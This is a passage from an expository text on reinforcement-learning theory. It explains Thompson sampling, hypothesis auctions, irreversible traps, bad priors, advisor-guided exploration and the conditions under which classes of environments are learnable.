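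If ν is true, Ville's inequality implies that with probability 1 this wealth has a finite maximum, which is unknown in advance. After enough halvings, the threshold allows for that maximum, and the true hypothesis stays in good standing from then on. The bettor also cannot go broke against ν, because the portion w_ν assigned to ν itself always has a payoff of 1 and so keeps its value.

On the real machine, suppose the list contains H and R with equal weights, with H current and R the challenger. If B pays on its first pull, wealth against H is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so H has a ratio of 0.2 and drops out at once. If B gives a blank instead, R has the ratio of 0.2 and loses its standing, although it is true. R still gets another trial, because a challenger needs only a higher promise and a nonzero probability for the history. If B then pays twice, the history is nine times as probable under R as under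 H, so H drops out and R becomes current.

If H had been true, these repeated trials of B would have taken few rounds. Step 1 more than doubles the round number each time, so at most about 20 trials fit in a million rounds. If each trial were one round longer than the last and ended as soon as the rules allowed, the trials would take about 200 rounds in all. Hypotheses with lower promises than the current one never get a trial.

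The agent may end up with a hypothesis that differs from the truth only on histories it never produces. Ryabko and Hutter prove that the agent still earns the best possible long-run average reward, provided the environments let it recover quickly enough from early mistakes. Their proof does not bound how long this takes.

### Drawing a hypothesis at random

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, needs neither a threshold nor a fixed order of trials. The agent begins with a prior probability w_ν for each hypothesis. After history h, it draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior distribution, which gives ν the probability

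w_ν · ν(h)/ξ(h)

and acts on the hypothesis it has drawn. This is the prior probability divided by the wealth of Ryabko and Hutter's bettor. A hypothesis against which the bettor has multiplied their money by 100 is thus one hundredth as likely to be drawn as it was at first.

If H and R start with probability one half each, the agent soon draws R and pulls B. A blank reduces R's probability to 0.1, so the agent takes ten draws on average to pull B again. If H is true, the waits between pulls grow roughly ninefold with each blank in excess of payments, and the agent pulls B only about eight times in a million rounds.

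*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to environments with memory. An agent that drew a new hypothesis every round might never complete a long run of unusual actions, so the paper's agent keeps each hypothesis for a stretch of rounds. The length of the stretch depends on how the agent discounts later rewards. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the next 459 rounds carry 99% of the total weight, and the agent might follow the best policy for the drawn hypothesis for that long before drawing again. The stretches get longer over time because the agent ignores a shrinking share of the weight.

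Leike and colleagues assume a countable list that contains the true environment with positive prior probability, and finite sets of actions and observations. They prove that the expected difference between the best discounted reward obtainable from the present history and what the agent's policy will obtain tends to zero. The proof gives no rate of convergence because the list can be so varied.

In his thesis, Leike explains the result by sorting hypotheses into three groups. In the first group, the policy that is optimal under the hypothesis is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so sampling these hypotheses does no harm. Hypotheses in the second group predict higher rewards than the agent can get, which it discovers by acting on them. Hypotheses in the third group predict rewards that are too low, and the agent tends to get higher rewards than they predict when it acts on a hypothesis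 from the first group.

The agent can still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rarer. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which one action reliably gives a reward of ½ and taking another action twice in a row gives nothing. For each k, there is a hypothesis that taking the second action twice in a row after round k leads to something better. No observation before round k can refute that hypothesis, so the agent keeps drawing such hypotheses and testing them. Each test refutes every hypothesis whose k has already passed. With a discount of 10% per round, an agent partway through a test loses at least a tenth of the value it could still have had.

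Leike and colleagues need two more assumptions to show that average regret tends to zero. An agent that has acted badly must be able to recover nearly all the remaining value by switching to the best policy, and the agent's planning horizon, the stretch of future it cares about, must grow more slowly than the time elapsed. The first assumption is hard to satisfy if each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, because the horizon then never lengthens and the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. A horizon that grows roughly as the square root of time meets both assumptions in a wide class of environments.

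Trying for the highest possible reward can also lose more than it gains. In another of their examples, one lever always gives 0.99. One of a hundred other levers gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent has no idea which is the good one. Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers on average before finding it. Over a hundred rounds, it loses about 50 units of reward compared with always pulling the best lever, whereas always pulling the safe lever loses 1. The search is worthwhile only if the agent will play for thousands of rounds. An agent that weighed the likely benefit of each experiment against the reward it would lose would stay with the safe lever in a short game. But such an agent may also give up permanently on the better option, as in the example of Rothschild's shop.

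### Hypotheses that bid for control

So far, each hypothesis has had to give a probability for every observation. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), a hypothesis only recommends one of the available options in each round and promises a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it. It makes no claim about the other options, so the agent can test everything it claims by following the recommendation.

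The theory is for agents with limited computing power. Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 or the value of a very remote binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, it should compute the digit, which is impractical. The common-sense choice is the 0.6, and the agent should learn to take it over a sequence of such choices.

The agent also estimates its reward in each round, and Oesterheld and colleagues call it rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must justify rejecting it with a record of rounds in which it did what the hypothesis recommended. Over those rounds, the total of rewards minus promises must tend to minus infinity.

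In any fair series of tests on the real two-lever machine, following the hypothesis "pull B, expect 0.85" earns an average of 0.05 a round more than it promises. The agent can't reject the hypothesis for a bad record, so the agent's estimate must be at least 0.85 in all but finitely many rounds. Its estimates may not exceed its rewards in the long run, so it must earn at least 0.85 on average, which it can do only by pulling B most of the time. The same argument works for every promise below 0.9, so the agent's average reward reaches 0.9. The hypothesis "pull A, expect 0.6" is accurate, but the agent need not test it because it promises less than the agent already earns.

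Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance each round. For example, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if that is smaller. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends and takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

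The allowance ensures that the agent never rejects a hypothesis without testing it. Suppose a hypothesis kept promising more than the agent's estimate but won only finitely many auctions. After its last win, its account could only grow, and since the sum of 1/n is infinite, the account would eventually pass 1. The hypothesis could then bid its full promise, which would sometimes exceed the winning bid. This is impossible because the highest bidder wins.

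A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Suppose an honest hypothesis bids 0.85 for B every round, and the third hypothesis on the list recommends A and promises 1. To win a round, the third hypothesis has to pay at least 0.85, and it gets back an average reward of 0.6, so it loses at least 0.25 per win on average. Its allowance adds up to about 1.6 over a million rounds, enough for about six wins. The allowances of all hypotheses total about 24 over the same period, and the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than that in total.

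Judging a hypothesis by whether the agent gets the promised reward avoids the earlier problem with the hypothesis that B pays with probability 0.95. A bettor would refute that hypothesis, and so would the auction in the long run. The hypothesis "pull B, expect 0.85" is an equally false description of the machine, but it keeps control because the agent gets at least what was promised.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show why the agent needs promises and can't compare the average rewards of the hypotheses it has tried. A policy that would do better than another in every round can still have the lower average if the agent happened to try it in rounds when all the options were poor. A promise can vary with the options on offer, so the agent compares the reward it gets from following a hypothesis with the reward promised for that round.

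They prove that the auction needs only slightly more computing than the hypotheses themselves. Some extra computing is unavoidable, because if the agent's choices were as easy to compute as its hypotheses, one hypothesis could always predict a reward of 1 for an option that the agent was not going to choose, and the agent would never test it. They also prove that if every round has an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and the agent can find that option and its guarantee with little enough computing, the agent's average reward will be at least the average guarantee. A similar result holds for options with random rewards whose averages are easy to compute, and for digits of π if they are unpredictable to an agent with limited computing power.

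A hypothesis that is tested infinitely often may still not be tested fairly. Take a game in which two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues show how two agents that meet their rationality criterion can cooperate in nearly every round. Both estimate their reward at, say, 0.5. Each tests the hypothesis "defect, expect 1" only in the rare rounds when the other also defects, so every test yields 0.2 and counts against the hypothesis. In most rounds the other player cooperates, and defecting would have earned the predicted 1. The same criterion also allows the two agents to settle on much less cooperative behaviour, as long as each earns more than it could guarantee alone by always making the same move.

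Finally, the criterion concerns only the current round's reward. Consider a machine on which A pays with probability 0.6 and a new lever, C, pays nothing but makes the next three pulls of A certain to pay. An agent that repeatedly pulls C once and then A three times earns 0.75 a round. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends C and accurately promises 0 for that round loses to "pull A, expect 0.6". If it promises 0.75, it wins, pays 0.75 and receives nothing. In the next three rounds, another hypothesis that recommends A after C and promises 1 outbids it and collects the rewards. The agent ends up pulling A nearly all the time and still meets both conditions for rationality.

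Oesterheld and colleagues say that they aim only at the best choice for the present decision, whatever its effect on later ones. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a comment on an online forum, discusses the harder case in which a reward may depend on any earlier decision. Ryabko and Hutter's algorithm and Thompson sampling can discover what C does because they leave one hypothesis in control for many rounds and judge it by everything that happens in those rounds. An auction could also sell control for a hundred rounds at a time, but a reward that arrived in the next hundred rounds would still go to the next winner.

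## Traps: actions whose harm cannot be undone

So far, an agent that tried the wrong lever lost a few payments and could then go back to the right one. Some mistakes, however, are permanent. A trap is an action, or a finite run of actions, after which the agent can no longer reach the best long-run reward. In a machine with traps, an agent can lose all its future reward by running a single test.

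### Two buttons

A machine has two buttons, a and b, and the agent's first press determines all later rewards. In environment X, pressing a first gives a reward of 1 in every round, and pressing b first gives nothing in any round. In environment Y, the buttons have the opposite effects. The agent knows that it is in X or Y, but not which.

Let p be the probability that a policy presses a first. In X, the policy's expected reward is p per round and an informed agent's is 1, so average regret is 1 − p. In Y, average regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½. An agent that chooses its first action by a fair coin toss has an average regret of exactly ½ in both environments, and no policy can guarantee less. Its expected total regret is half the number of rounds, or 500 units of reward over a thousand rounds.

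The first observation is enough to tell X from Y. If X is true, the agent gets a reward when it presses a and nothing when it presses b. Y gives each of these outcomes probability zero, so either one refutes Y at every level.

Each hypothesis is therefore as easy as possible to refute, but the class containing both is impossible to learn. With H and its rival R, the agent finds out which is true after a few pulls of B and can use the answer for the rest of the game. Here the agent gets the evidence only after making the one choice that the evidence could have improved. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses such a pair, with Heaven and Hell as the two outcomes, as its example of an unlearnable class.

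The problem comes from pairing the two environments, since an agent that considers only X will press a and have no regret. A safe test would also solve it. Suppose a third button gives no reward for one round but lights a lamp beside the good button. An agent that presses it first loses one unit of reward in total, so the class becomes learnable even though both traps remain.

Regret also depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty between chance within a hypothesis and doubt about which hypothesis is true. Suppose its only hypothesis is that the machine tosses a fair coin after the first press to decide whether to pay for ever or never. Every policy then has an expected reward of ½ a round and zero regret, so neither button is a trap. An agent that thinks X and Y equally likely has the same expected reward, but its expected regret is ½ a round because it is compared with an agent that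 knew which was real.

### False alarms

A false belief that an action is a trap is hard to get rid of. Let J be the hypothesis that lever A pays with probability 0.6 and that a single pull of lever B jams the machine, which then never pays again. J is right about A, but B actually pays with probability 0.9 and does not jam the machine. An agent that only pulls A cannot distinguish J from the truth. If it pulls B, the first payment refutes J, but if J were true, that pull would have ended all rewards.

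*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out and might be missing a great deal.

A longer game doesn't make such a test more attractive. Suppose the agent gives J a probability of q and R, which describes the real machine correctly, a probability of 1 − q. With n rounds to go, it expects 0.6n from always pulling A and 0.9(1 − q)n from switching to B. It should switch if q is below one third, regardless of n, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. With H in place of J, testing B would lose only about 1.25 units if H were true, so even an agent that gave R a probability of 0.01 should test B in any game much longer than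 400 rounds.

The methods of the previous section do not account for this difference. An optimistic agent that considers R and J pulls B at once, because R predicts a higher reward. Thompson sampling draws R with the probability the agent currently assigns to it, and pulling A never changes that probability because R and J make the same predictions about A. Even if the agent starts 95% sure of J, it is more likely than not to have pulled B after fourteen draws, and it is certain to do so eventually.

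### A prior that forbids exploration

An agent that gives J a probability above one third can stay with A for ever and never find out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a suitably chosen prior can keep a Bayesian agent on almost any policy in this way. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which gives positive probability to, roughly, every environment that a computer program can simulate. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to the same range.

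The construction starts from any such prior, with its mixture ξ, and any computable policy π, such as "always pull A". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ while the agent acts as π would, and a reward of 0 for ever from the first departure. They then form a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight in ξ′, so the new prior rules nothing out.

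While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. The weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is less than ε. The expected reward for following π is whatever ξ predicts. The agent therefore follows π as long as that prediction is above ε.

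With ε = 0.1, the share of ν is about 0.91 and a pull of B is worth at most 0.09 to the agent. Once it has learned that A pays with probability 0.6, it will never pull B, however good B is. Leike and Hutter also describe a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Under the prior, the agent can keep following a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them. It can abandon π only if the value it expects from following π falls to ε or less.

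Leike extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain ξ. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure from π. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original. J is such a twin of R, where π is "always pull A".

Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but they could not find a satisfactory test for naturalness. Priors of this kind usually favour environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. Requiring short translators to and from some reference language leaves open which reference language to choose. The requirement might not do much to exclude these priors anyway, since translating the reference language's programs into a language that produces the punishing prior takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or four bits for ε = 0.1.

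A designer could force the agent to explore for a learning period before letting it follow its beliefs. A contributor to the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* doubts that this helps much, because an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. A bad prior may include environments that lead to disaster later and that no observation during the learning period can refute.

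### Agents that try everything

An agent can instead keep exploring forever. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its policy's value approaches the best value obtainable from the current history, with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap between the two values tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent that achieves the strong version if its planning horizon is bounded, although Leike and Hutter had listed that version as impossible. Thompson sampling achieves the weak version.

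Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so they don't penalize earlier mistakes. If the agent presses the wrong one of our two buttons in the first round, it is optimal from the second round on, because no policy could then earn anything.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous. Their main assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some fixed bound less than 1. The agent may still get the highest possible reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future it cares about.

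They also say that an event remains accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and a fixed computable plan, carried out from that situation for a fixed number of rounds, causes the event with at least some fixed positive probability. They prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

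For the proof, suppose that the machine has a red button which the agent can press in any round, and that with positive probability the agent presses it exactly 100 times. Consider a second environment that behaves like the real one until the 101st press and then gives a reward of 1 for ever. This environment is computable if the real one is, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal in it too. If the agent stops after 100 presses, it sees the same history in both environments. In the second, it could then get a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button again, but its own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because of the No Heaven assumption. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.

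The same argument works for any other number of presses, so the agent presses the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this by induction to every computable plan of finite length, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each press of the red button destroys the agent with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving is 0.37 after 100 presses and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

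An agent that has pressed the button n times cannot have refuted the hypothesis that press n + 1 leads to permanent bliss. Only that press can refute it, and the agent then faces the same hypothesis about press n + 2. An agent that insists on doing well whichever of these hypotheses is true can never stop testing them.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that a chess program loses nothing if it cannot destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that had no way left to come to harm would have lost most of its ability to act.

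The weak version of the standard gives a slightly weaker result: either the event happens, or the situations that allow it stop making up a positive share of all rounds. Neither theorem limits how long the event can take, so destruction may be a long way off. Both theorems apply only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. An agent that does not try to succeed in the worlds where one more press brings bliss can stop pressing.

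### Weighing the risk

A Bayesian agent gives up on some worlds in this way. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown round i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns prior probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward, and divides the rest among the values of i in proportion to 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). It values a reward in each round 10% less than the same reward one round earlier.

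Counting rounds from 0, an agent that tries action 1 once at the start expects a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 if it never tries, so early exploration is worthwhile. Suppose it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will ever pay is now 1/103, and a further try has a value of at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries again. If i is 200, it will get half the available reward from then on.

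In the two-button example, an agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 presses a. It has no regret if X is true and the largest possible regret if Y is true. Its expected regret under its prior is 0.1, the lowest of any policy, but it no longer has a guarantee of low regret under each hypothesis.

According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, if a countable class is learnable, the best Bayesian policies learn it under any prior that gives each hypothesis positive probability. Leike and Hutter's prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, but the agent still gets stuck because that class is not learnable. How well such an agent does therefore depends on whether its prior is sensible about dangers it has never met.

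### Asking an advisor

A designer may know which actions are dangerous but be unable to write that knowledge down as a prior. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent learns which actions are dangerous from an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts itself or lets the advisor act and observes the advisor's action and its result.

Kosoy assumes a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes an environment with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and gives the probabilities of the advisor's actions in each state. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε. It need not be good at the task. If no action is a trap, an advisor that picks at random is sane for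 small enough ε, but an agent that always delegated to it would have high regret.

The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for several rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe whichever of those hypotheses is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

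With ε = 0.1, a sane advisor always pulls A under J, because B is a trap, but pulls B with probability above 0.1 under R. When the agent draws R and wants to pull B, it delegates because J's advisor would never pull B. If R is true, the advisor will soon pull B itself, which refutes J. If J is true, the advisor pulls A every time, and each pull multiplies the wealth of a bettor who bets against R by at least 1/0.9. After 29 pulls that wealth exceeds 20, which refutes the claim that B is the better lever without anyone having pulled B.

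This is consistent with the theorem that an agent cannot refute claims about actions it never takes, because the hypotheses now also predict the advisor's actions, which the agent observes. The bettor is testing R together with the assumption that the advisor is sane. If an advisor avoided B out of superstition, the agent would come to believe J on the real machine, and nothing it saw later would correct it.

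The discount factor γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, and n = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most in proportion to n^(3/4), so average regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The number of delegations grows roughly as n^(1/4). If n becomes 10,000 times as large, the bound on total regret becomes 1,000 times as large and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations. The bounds get worse when there are more hypotheses or when the advisor takes the best action less often. The designer must set the threshold and the length of the stretches in advance for a particular γ.

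Cohen and colleagues get a weaker guarantee from weaker assumptions. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment and leaves all exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because its prior has finite uncertainty, the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, but there is no bound on how long this takes and no guarantee that Mentee's reward approaches the best possible.

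The test environment for Mentee was a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and deferred to it in about 7% of rounds. Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

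Mentee explores only as safely as its mentor does, and it can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own wrong beliefs. Letting the mentor veto dangerous actions would interfere less with the agent. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a complicated sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. One of them advises, in the post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, having a trusted person explore for you because exploration isn't safe.

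### Assuming that there are no traps

Most theorems about learning agents assume that traps don't exist. A common assumption is ergodicity, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Weaker conditions require only that the agent can recover nearly all of its future reward after a mistake. Another approach divides time into episodes and either resets the environment after each one or measures regret in each episode with earlier mistakes taken as given. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret by this second measure, if built for broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not when flying a spaceship or operating on a patient.

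People sometimes remove the traps from someone else's environment. Cohen and colleagues compare an agent to a child whose parents arrange its surroundings so that it could break an arm but not its neck. By the time the parents stop, the child should know enough to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

Adults and societies have no such parents, but many avoid traps anyway. In an online exchange, Kosoy suggested that humanity mostly survives because its environment is forgiving. A single person or small group can rarely lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history is then a little like episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

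The other participant replied that people avoid traps by thinking. For example, they restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, and they avoid nuclear war without having fought one to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that "learning" here meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, and that an agent can use reasoning to skip a test it already knows to be a bad idea. The open question was which environments reliably let an agent gain that knowledge in time. Kosoy proposed that each new layer of reality might be safe to explore for someone who had studied the previous ones.

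The critic remained worried about agents that are built to learn everything. An agent that gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, and acted on hypotheses it sampled, would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it sampled. Kosoy expected such an agent to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, but offered no proof.

They also disagreed about a two-button panel like the one above. The critic would rule out neither environment, and would give up regret guarantees in favour of maximising expected reward under a good prior. Kosoy thought this was the wrong direction, partly because an agent with a simple prior might decide that raising its left arm could send it to hell, and so never raise it. Kosoy wanted a theory that explains why intelligence works in our world. The critic replied that evolution had tried many simple priors and kept one that worked, but later agreed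 with Kosoy that the existence of such a prior needs explaining. Kosoy conceded that the proposal about layers might only amount to assuming that the class is learnable.

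## Which classes of hypotheses can be learned

Whether an agent can learn depends on the whole class of hypotheses it considers. As in the two-button example, adding one hypothesis to a learnable class can make it unlearnable.

### Two ways to define learning

The first definition uses discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

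The weights add up to 1, so the value and the regret measured with it are both a kind of average. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret in every environment of the class tends to zero as γ tends to 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this "non-anytime" learnability because the agent may use a different policy for each discount factor.

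Suppose the class contains only H, under which lever B pays with probability 0.1, and R, under which B pays with probability 0.9. The agent pulls B ten times and stays with it if at least five pulls pay. If H is true, the trial loses 5 units of reward on average, which matters less as γ approaches 1. But with probability 0.0016, B pays at least five times and the agent then loses 0.5 a round forever, so regret never falls below about 0.0008. To learn the class, the agent needs more trial pulls when γ is closer to 1, and the definition allows the number of pulls to depend on γ.

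Ryabko and Hutter use the second definition, based on long-run averages. They call a policy self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward over the first m rounds tends with probability 1 to the best possible long-run average. The agent must use one policy for all time, without knowing how long the game will last. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses an intermediate definition, in which the agent knows its lifespan m and may plan for it, and its expected average reward must approach the best possible as m grows.

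All three definitions concern limits, so a learnable class may still take impractically long to learn.

### Building up from finite lists

A countable class of environments is learnable in the discounted sense if every finite subset of it is. To prove this, we number the environments e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. For each n, some family of policies learns the first n environments, so there is a discount factor γₙ beyond which that family has regret below 1/n in all of them. We can choose these thresholds so that they increase towards 1. When γ lies between γₙ and γₙ₊₁, the agent uses the nth family's policy for γ. As γ tends to 1, n grows without limit, so each environment is eventually among the first n, and from then on the agent's regret in it is below 1/n.

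The proof gives no common rate for the whole class. The agent's regret in the millionth environment on the list may be high until γ passes the millionth threshold.

Lever machines are an easier case. If the agent usually pulls the lever with the best average so far, and keeps trying the others at a rate that tends to zero, without ever stopping, every lever's average converges to its true value. The agent then pulls a best lever in nearly all rounds. This one policy works for every machine with finitely many levers, an uncountable class because a payment probability can be any real number from 0 to 1.

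A common rate exists here. Cesa-Bianchi's bound on the regret of the upper-confidence rule grows as the gap Δ between the levers shrinks, but regret after n rounds also cannot exceed Δn, since each wrong pull loses Δ. With two levers and a million rounds, the smaller of these two limits is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 a round, whatever the payment probabilities.

In environments with memory, a mistake can affect later rounds, so we need a condition that lets the agent recover. Suppose the environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends, perhaps randomly, on the present state and action. Suppose also that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. Any class of such environments is learnable. The bird feeder meets these conditions, since the bird can always step on another lever. Hypothesis J fails the second condition because the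 machine can't leave the jammed state.

If the agent can see the state, the proof for a finite list is short. The agent first tries each action in each state until it knows with high confidence which environment it is in. Then it goes to a state that the best policy would visit and follows that policy. The expected number of rounds before it starts following that policy depends on the list and the required confidence, but not on γ, so the share of the total value that comes from those rounds tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

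Hidden states make this harder, because the agent may know the environment but not its present state. Instead of resetting the environment, the agent can take a series of random actions, which has a positive probability of ending in any given state. It then follows the best policy for one hypothesis and checks whether its rewards are as high as the hypothesis predicts. If they are lower, the hypothesis may be false, or the agent may have started from the wrong state, so it needs several failures before rejecting the hypothesis. Ryabko and Hutter cite algorithms published by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour in 2005 that are optimal in any environment of this kind.

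### Why Bayesian agents learn what is learnable

If some family of policies learns a countable class, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, provided the prior gives every member positive weight. To prove this, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and choose a finite set of members that carries, say, 99.9% of the prior weight. The successful family's regret tends to zero on each of these, and the remaining members add at most 0.001 to its weighted average regret. The same argument works for any share below 100%, so this average tends to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies minimize the weighted average regret, so theirs tends to zero too. Since every member has positive weight, their regret must also tend to zero on each member.

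The Bayes-optimal policy has, by definition, the lowest weighted average regret of any policy, so its weighted average tends to zero as well. No single term can exceed the total, which gives

regret in ν ≤ (weighted average regret) / w_ν

If the weighted average regret is 0.001, a member with weight 0.1 has regret of at most 0.01. For a member with weight one in a million, the bound is 1,000, and it becomes useful only once the weighted average falls below one in a million.

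Hutter proved the version for long lifespans, assuming only that a successful policy exists for the class. This condition is obviously necessary, and it is also sufficient. In principle, a designer with a learnable class therefore needs no special exploration schedule, because the Bayes-optimal policy already explores enough.

The argument requires a prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight, because the agent may do arbitrarily badly in an environment of weight zero without affecting its weighted average. No prior can give every member of an uncountable class positive weight, so for a class such as all two-lever machines, the argument cannot guarantee success on each machine.

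Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, even for unlearnable classes. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one, since such a policy would have a higher weighted average. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. On the two-button machine, an agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 presses a, which is Pareto-optimal, but always pressing b is also Pareto-optimal.

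### Recoverability and value-stability

It is enough for an agent to be able to recover its rewards, even if it cannot return to every state. For example, an agent might leave a hallway on the first round and never be able to re-enter it, but this does not matter if all the rewards are further in. Ryabko and Hutter base two conditions on this idea.

An environment is recoverable if, after any history that can occur, some policy still achieves the best upper long-run average with probability 1. The upper long-run average is the highest level that the running average keeps returning to, however low it falls in between. A recoverable environment has no traps in this sense, but recovery may take arbitrarily long.

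Value-stability also limits the cost of recovery. Imagine one person who wastes k rounds and then learns what the environment is, and another who acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first person can keep pace with the second from then on, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. Let Lₙ be the amount by which the first person's reward over the next n rounds falls short of the second person's expected reward. After any history of k rounds, and for any ε > 0, some policy must satisfy

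P(Lₙ > d(k) + εn) ≤ φ(n)

where d(k)/k tends to zero and the numbers φ(1), φ(2), … have a finite sum. The functions d and φ may depend on ε, but not on what happened in the k rounds.

Ryabko and Hutter illustrate the difference with an endless row of levers, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent starts at lever 0. In each round it can pull the current lever, move one place to the right, or move back. Only pulls can give a reward. In the first version, a move back takes the agent to lever 0. An informed agent looking for ever better levers can walk slowly enough to be at most √t places along after t rounds. An agent that has wasted k rounds can return to lever 0 in one move and catch up in about √k more. After 10,000 wasted rounds, catching up takes about 100 rounds, or 1% of the time wasted, so the environment is value-stable.

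In the second version, a move back covers one place, lever 0 always gives a reward and the others never do. An agent that has walked 10,000 places to the right needs 10,000 moves to return. The environment is recoverable because the agent can always get back, and the walk has no effect on its long-run average reward. But the number of moves needed to return grows in proportion to the distance walked, so the environment is not value-stable.

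If every environment in a countable class is value-stable, a single policy is self-optimizing for the whole class. The proof uses an algorithm that compares a current hypothesis with a challenger. Value-stability lets the algorithm recover from each failed challenge without lasting damage to its average reward.

If every environment is merely recoverable, a simpler algorithm is enough to give one policy that achieves the best upper average in all of them. The agent goes through the list so that each hypothesis comes up infinitely often. It follows the best policy for the current hypothesis until its average reward over the whole history is close to the best average that hypothesis predicts, or until the hypothesis no longer appears consistent with the history. Each time the true hypothesis comes up, the agent gets closer to the best average than before, though its average may fall far while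 it follows the others.

The finite-state environments with visible states are value-stable because the expected time to travel between two states is finite. Passive environments in which the agent is rewarded for predicting are also value-stable, because the agent can start predicting correctly as soon as it knows the truth.

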